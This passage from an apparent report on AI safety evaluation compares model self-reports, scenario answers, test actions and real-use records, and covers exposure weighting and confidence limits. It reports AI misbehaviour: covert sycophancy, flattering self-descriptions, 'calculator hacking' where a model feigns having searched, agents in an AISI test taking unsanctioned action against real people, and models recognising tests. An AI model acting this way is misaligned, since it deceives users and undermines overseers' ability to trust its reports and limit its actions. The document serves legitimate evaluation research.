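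On the first three of these tasks, broad personality traits had correlations of at most 0.07 with behaviour. Answers to specific questions correlated much more strongly with behaviour when the model gave them in the same conversation as the task. The table shows the results for specific questions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
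| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly consistent across the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire had apparently changed how the models behaved. Since users don't normally start a chat with a questionnaire about sycophancy, the result from separate conversations is the relevant one.

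By contrast, the negative correlation for implicit bias persisted. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers. Counting the stated intention in the model's favour would have raised its score in the conditions where it did worse.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept strong positive correlations of about 0.65 in separate conversations, but none of the other nine models had a clearly positive correlation. Finding a correlation for one model is therefore no reason to trust another model's self-reports.

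### Knowledge of AI in general

Even a self-report that predicts behaviour may contain no knowledge specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking. They measured how often each model showed a given behaviour under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer in each school subject. They then compared several ways of predicting which conditions would have higher rates.

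| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's self-report, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's self-report, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' self-reports, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

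Seeing the items improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Other models' self-reports predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave when describing themselves.

After allowing for other models' measured behaviour, a model's self-report on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour. Self-reports may therefore add a little information beyond what other models' behaviour provides, though some of the correlation could come from reading the items well. The correlation is also far too weak to decide which of two models is safer.

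Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. Averaging self-reports with test results would make the models look safer and add almost no information about them. Self-reports should stay out of a safety score, but an evaluator can publish them separately to show where a model's description of itself is wrong.

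### What to average and what to keep separate

Averaging behaviour over many scenarios is still worthwhile when measuring, for example, how impulsive a model's advice is, because the result on any one scenario depends heavily on its details. But the form of a question affects all of a model's answers more strongly than it affects a person's. In Contreras's study, direct questions and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

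The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal this problem if every scenario has the same format. Suppose again that scenarios correlate at 0.2, but half of that correlation comes from the disposition and half from how each model reacts to a forced choice. For 20 forced-choice scenarios, the formula still gives a reliability of 0.83. But the disposition accounts for only about 42% of the variance in average scores, so the average would correlate at 0.42 with an equally long test in another format.

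Adding more forced-choice scenarios could never raise that figure above 0.5, because the effect of the format doesn't cancel out. Spreading the same 20 scenarios evenly over four formats would raise the correlation with a similar test in four other formats to about 0.61. For models, evaluators who follow the old advice to combine many situations also have to combine different ways of asking. They should also publish the result for each format, since a model that gives safe advice only when it is allowed to stay neutral will behave differently with a user who demands an answer.

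Averaging scenarios that measure different dispositions can hide large differences between models, even when the combined score looks reliable. Suppose ten scenarios measure empathy and ten measure impulsiveness, scenarios on the same trait correlate at 0.2, and the two traits are unrelated. The average correlation over all pairs of scenarios is about 0.095, so the formula gives the combined score a reliability of 0.68, only slightly below the 0.71 for each trait alone. But a model that scores 80% for empathy and 20% for impulsiveness would get the same combined score of 50% as a model with the opposite results, even though the two could give completely different advice to someone about to spend their savings.

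## From chosen actions in tests to conduct in use

Most of the scenarios above ask a model for advice, or for a decision it never has to carry out. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the work they chose. The models faced three kinds of choice:

- Length: a short version of a task or one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors.
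- Questions: which of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora. The rest were "leisure" questions, written to match what models produce when they can write about anything.
- Jobs: which of two professional tasks to start, from nine sectors such as manufacturing and real estate.

Each model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then began the task. To save money, the researchers cut off the job tasks after a couple of hundred words, without telling the models. They then converted each model's choices into ratings on the scale used for chess players and compared the models' rankings.

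| What the models ranked | Median correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| Types of question | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 0.63 |
| Job sectors | 0.53 |
| Individual job tasks | 0.46 |

Agreement is higher for types and sectors than for single items, probably because averaging 20 questions or tasks removes some of the chance in each rating. The lower agreement on jobs could reflect position bias rather than different preferences. Many models favoured one position, some the first task and others the second. Among models that answered without reasoning first, the average bias on job tasks was 417 points, which means that a model would pick the task in its favoured position about 92% of the time if both tasks were equally attractive. The researchers randomised the order and adjusted for the bias, but choices that mostly follow position contain little information about the tasks.

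The result most relevant to safety is that all 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. But users rarely offer a chatbot a choice of questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model answers honestly when it can't avoid the question.

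### What acting adds to stating a choice

Making a model do the work it chose lets an evaluator check whether it follows through, and how well, but doesn't prove that the requirement changed the choice. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that only stated a preference, so they can't measure the requirement's effect. They argue that the choices have real consequences because the models must do the work. A person who picks a tedious task loses an hour to boredom, but nobody knows whether a model loses anything by doing the work. Giving the same models the same pairs, with and without the requirement to do the work, would show whether it changes their choices.

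*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to linking statements and actions. Models rated their motivation for individual tasks, and in separate sessions they chose between two tasks and carried one out. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher, and when a model's choice was consistent, its chosen task had scored 12 points higher on average. Self-reports can therefore predict some choices, at least when they concern the tasks on offer, but a preference between harmless tasks is very different from a safety disposition.

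Models can also look more alike in what they write than in what they do. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative in tone. When the models had free time with a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An evaluator who saw only the essays would probably have expected the models to behave more alike.

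### From a failure rate to exposure

An action in a test says little about how often it will happen in use, which also depends on how often users create the situation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a simple adjustment:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, taking the shares from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below is calculated from the paper's inputs because the paper's own table appears to swap the results for violence and sexual content.

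| Category | Harmful requests refused | Share of real requests | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The failure rate for sexual content is seven times the rate for self-harm, but the estimated number of failures is about 800 times as high. These figures are rough because WildChat's users may not resemble a company's customers, and real requests in a category may be milder than the benchmark's prompts.

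If an evaluator adds up failures across categories, each category is weighted by its share of requests. Suppose model P fails on 2% of self-harm requests and 15% of sexual ones, while model Q fails on 10% and 14%. In a million requests with the shares above, P would fail 8,905 times in these two categories and Q 8,352 times. Q looks safer, although it mishandles five times as many self-harm requests. Weighting by exposure alone is therefore a poor way to compare models when some failures do much more damage than others.

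The paper's second illustration estimates damage in money. It considers a platform with 1,000 daily users and asks what copyright failures might cost it in a year:

- GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests in a jailbreak test.
- About 1% of real requests resemble jailbreaks.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit.
- The platform receives 3.65 million requests a year.
- A typical award is $31,591.

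Multiplying these gives about $14,000, which the paper rounds to $10,000. The failure rate is the only input that comes from a benchmark, and errors in the others could easily change the result tenfold. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject, not just copyright. The 0.2% comes from dividing lawsuits by takedown notices, but copyright owners are less likely to discover text in a private chat than on a public website. Both problems probably make the estimate too high.

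Using the typical award, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large awards, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, their ordinary average is about $400,000 and the yearly cost rises to about $180,000. The paper presents its figure as an illustration, and a company should treat it as one.

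The third illustration concerns US teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers below the "Good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yet the paper estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm is about 14 times as large, mainly because it assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%.

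Dividing each burden by the estimated number of conversations reverses the order, giving about 0.34 per conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.52 for Claude. The total is more useful to a health authority deciding which company to approach first, and the per-conversation figure is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot. The per-conversation comparison is still uncertain, because the AI judge gave the same score as an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

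### What zero failures can rule out

Many tests of severe behaviour find no failures at all. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent trials is (1 − p)^500. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

In a million similar uses, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 6,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but 500 trials can't establish that. An evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

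The limit also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses one failure in five, the limit rises to about 0.75%. If the 500 trials are ten scenarios with 50 rewordings each, and rewording never changes the result, they count as only ten independent trials and the limit rises to 26%.

### Why a rate needs a separate account of severity

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. Some agents used what others had left behind, so the runs weren't entirely independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

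The overall rate also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and errors in the setup made some runs harder than intended. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so multiplying 8.2% by the number of agents in use would not give a reliable estimate of how many behave this way.

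The rate would still be 8.2% if each of the ten runs had contained only one trivial breach of the rules. AISI therefore assessed the potential harm of each event separately. It counted 19 actions, most of them connected to one agent's sustained activity, and found no real-world harm from them. But it reports that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. A report should give both the potential severity of an action and its outcome, because an evaluator who recorded only actual damage would have missed these cases.

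Serious events can occur even at very low rates. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents affecting real organisations, a rate of about 0.002%. This rate can't be compared directly with AISI's 8.2%, because most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the model no way to reach a real organisation.

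Combining rate and severity in one number requires more weights. The teenage mental-health benchmark scores four levels of clinical urgency as 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so ten cases at the second level count as much as one at the highest. Experts chose these values, but other experts might reasonably count a hundred such cases as equal to one at the highest level. Publishing the number of failures at each level lets readers apply their own values. Few evaluators could currently do this, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels.

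### Forecasts from real conversations

A developer can test a new model on what users actually wrote, instead of estimating how often they create a situation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The same AI judge counted bad replies in this test and, after release, in real use.

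The table compares their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its results on OpenAI's older test of forbidden content, described earlier.

| Category | Failures on the older test | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
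| Extremism | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

On the older test, GPT-5.4 failed more often on violent content than on sexual content. In use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violent content. The model also had a perfect test score on nonviolent wrongdoing, but in use it failed in that category about 11 times in every 100,000 replies.

The forecasts were better than the older test at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 rates for forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 cases and the older test in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The researchers had also improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results.

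The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. A developer who relied on that forecast and had a limit of 10 would have approved the model by mistake. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

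These forecasts cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not business accounts or coding agents. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's internal coding sessions, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

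Even this much data can miss rare failures. With about 700,000 replies, the researchers could expect to find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least 29 times per million. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

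It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness of being tested. In some, the model's behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing written statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to trust a result less, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

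Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. AISI still can't say how far the agents in its incident believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did, the test may overstate what they would knowingly do to real people, although an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation can also do harm.

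Real conversations can't solve this problem for the most serious risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, and a developer has no real examples to replay. Developers therefore need invented scenarios for these risks, and should publish how often the model recognised them as tests.

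### One disposition, four kinds of evidence

Psychologists distinguish between what people say about themselves, how observers rate them and what they do. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) argues that research on language models has relied almost entirely on the first two. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares 14 models' self-reports with their actions for 23 everyday habits, such as what an agent does when it can't meet all of a user's requirements. The self-reports only partly matched what the models did.

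A safety report could extend this comparison to four kinds of evidence about one disposition, as the table does for an imaginary coding agent that sometimes deletes files without permission.

| Evidence | What the evaluator counts | Result | 95% interval | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's own estimate of how often it would do this | 0% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
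| Scenario response | Answers that recommend deleting without asking | 8 of 400 (2%) | 1.0% to 3.9% | +2 points |
| Action in a test | Runs in which it deletes without asking | 36 of 300 (12%) | 8.8% to 16.2% | +10 points |
| Record in use | Real tasks in which it deletes without asking | 90 of 30,000 (0.3%) | 0.24% to 0.37% | −11.7 points |

All four rows should use the same definition and the same version of the agent. The last row should include only tasks in which the agent could have deleted files, because counting every conversation would make the rate look lower.

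Each difference suggests something to investigate. The agent usually gives good advice about deletion but often ignores it while working, so training it to give better advice may not help. Software that blocks deletion until the user agrees would be a more reliable fix.

The gap between the test and real use has at least two possible explanations. The test may contain unusually tempting situations, or the company's monitoring may miss deletions. Reviewers could check a random sample of 3,000 tasks that the monitor did not flag. If they found six unauthorised deletions, the monitor would have missed about 60 in total, and the true rate would be about 0.5% instead of 0.3%. Most of the gap would remain, which would suggest that the test situations are unusually tempting.

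If an AI judge produced the scores, people should also check some of them. Contreras found that models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Agreement between a self-report and an AI judge may therefore reflect assumptions the two models share.

The report also needs a note on severity. Of the 90 deletions in use, 84 might have been easy to reverse, five might have lost someone a day's work and one might have destroyed a customer database.

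Before release there is no record of use, so a developer could put a clearly labelled forecast in the last row and add the observed rate later. Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations, but public ones may be good enough for a rough forecast about a chatbot. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from WildChat instead of OpenAI's recent data, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

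Which row matters most depends on the decision. A company that wants to keep using the agent for the same work should rely mainly on the record in use. A company that plans to give it access to a new system has no such record for that system, so it should pay more attention to the test. The average of the four rows, about 3.6%, doesn't estimate the risk in either case.
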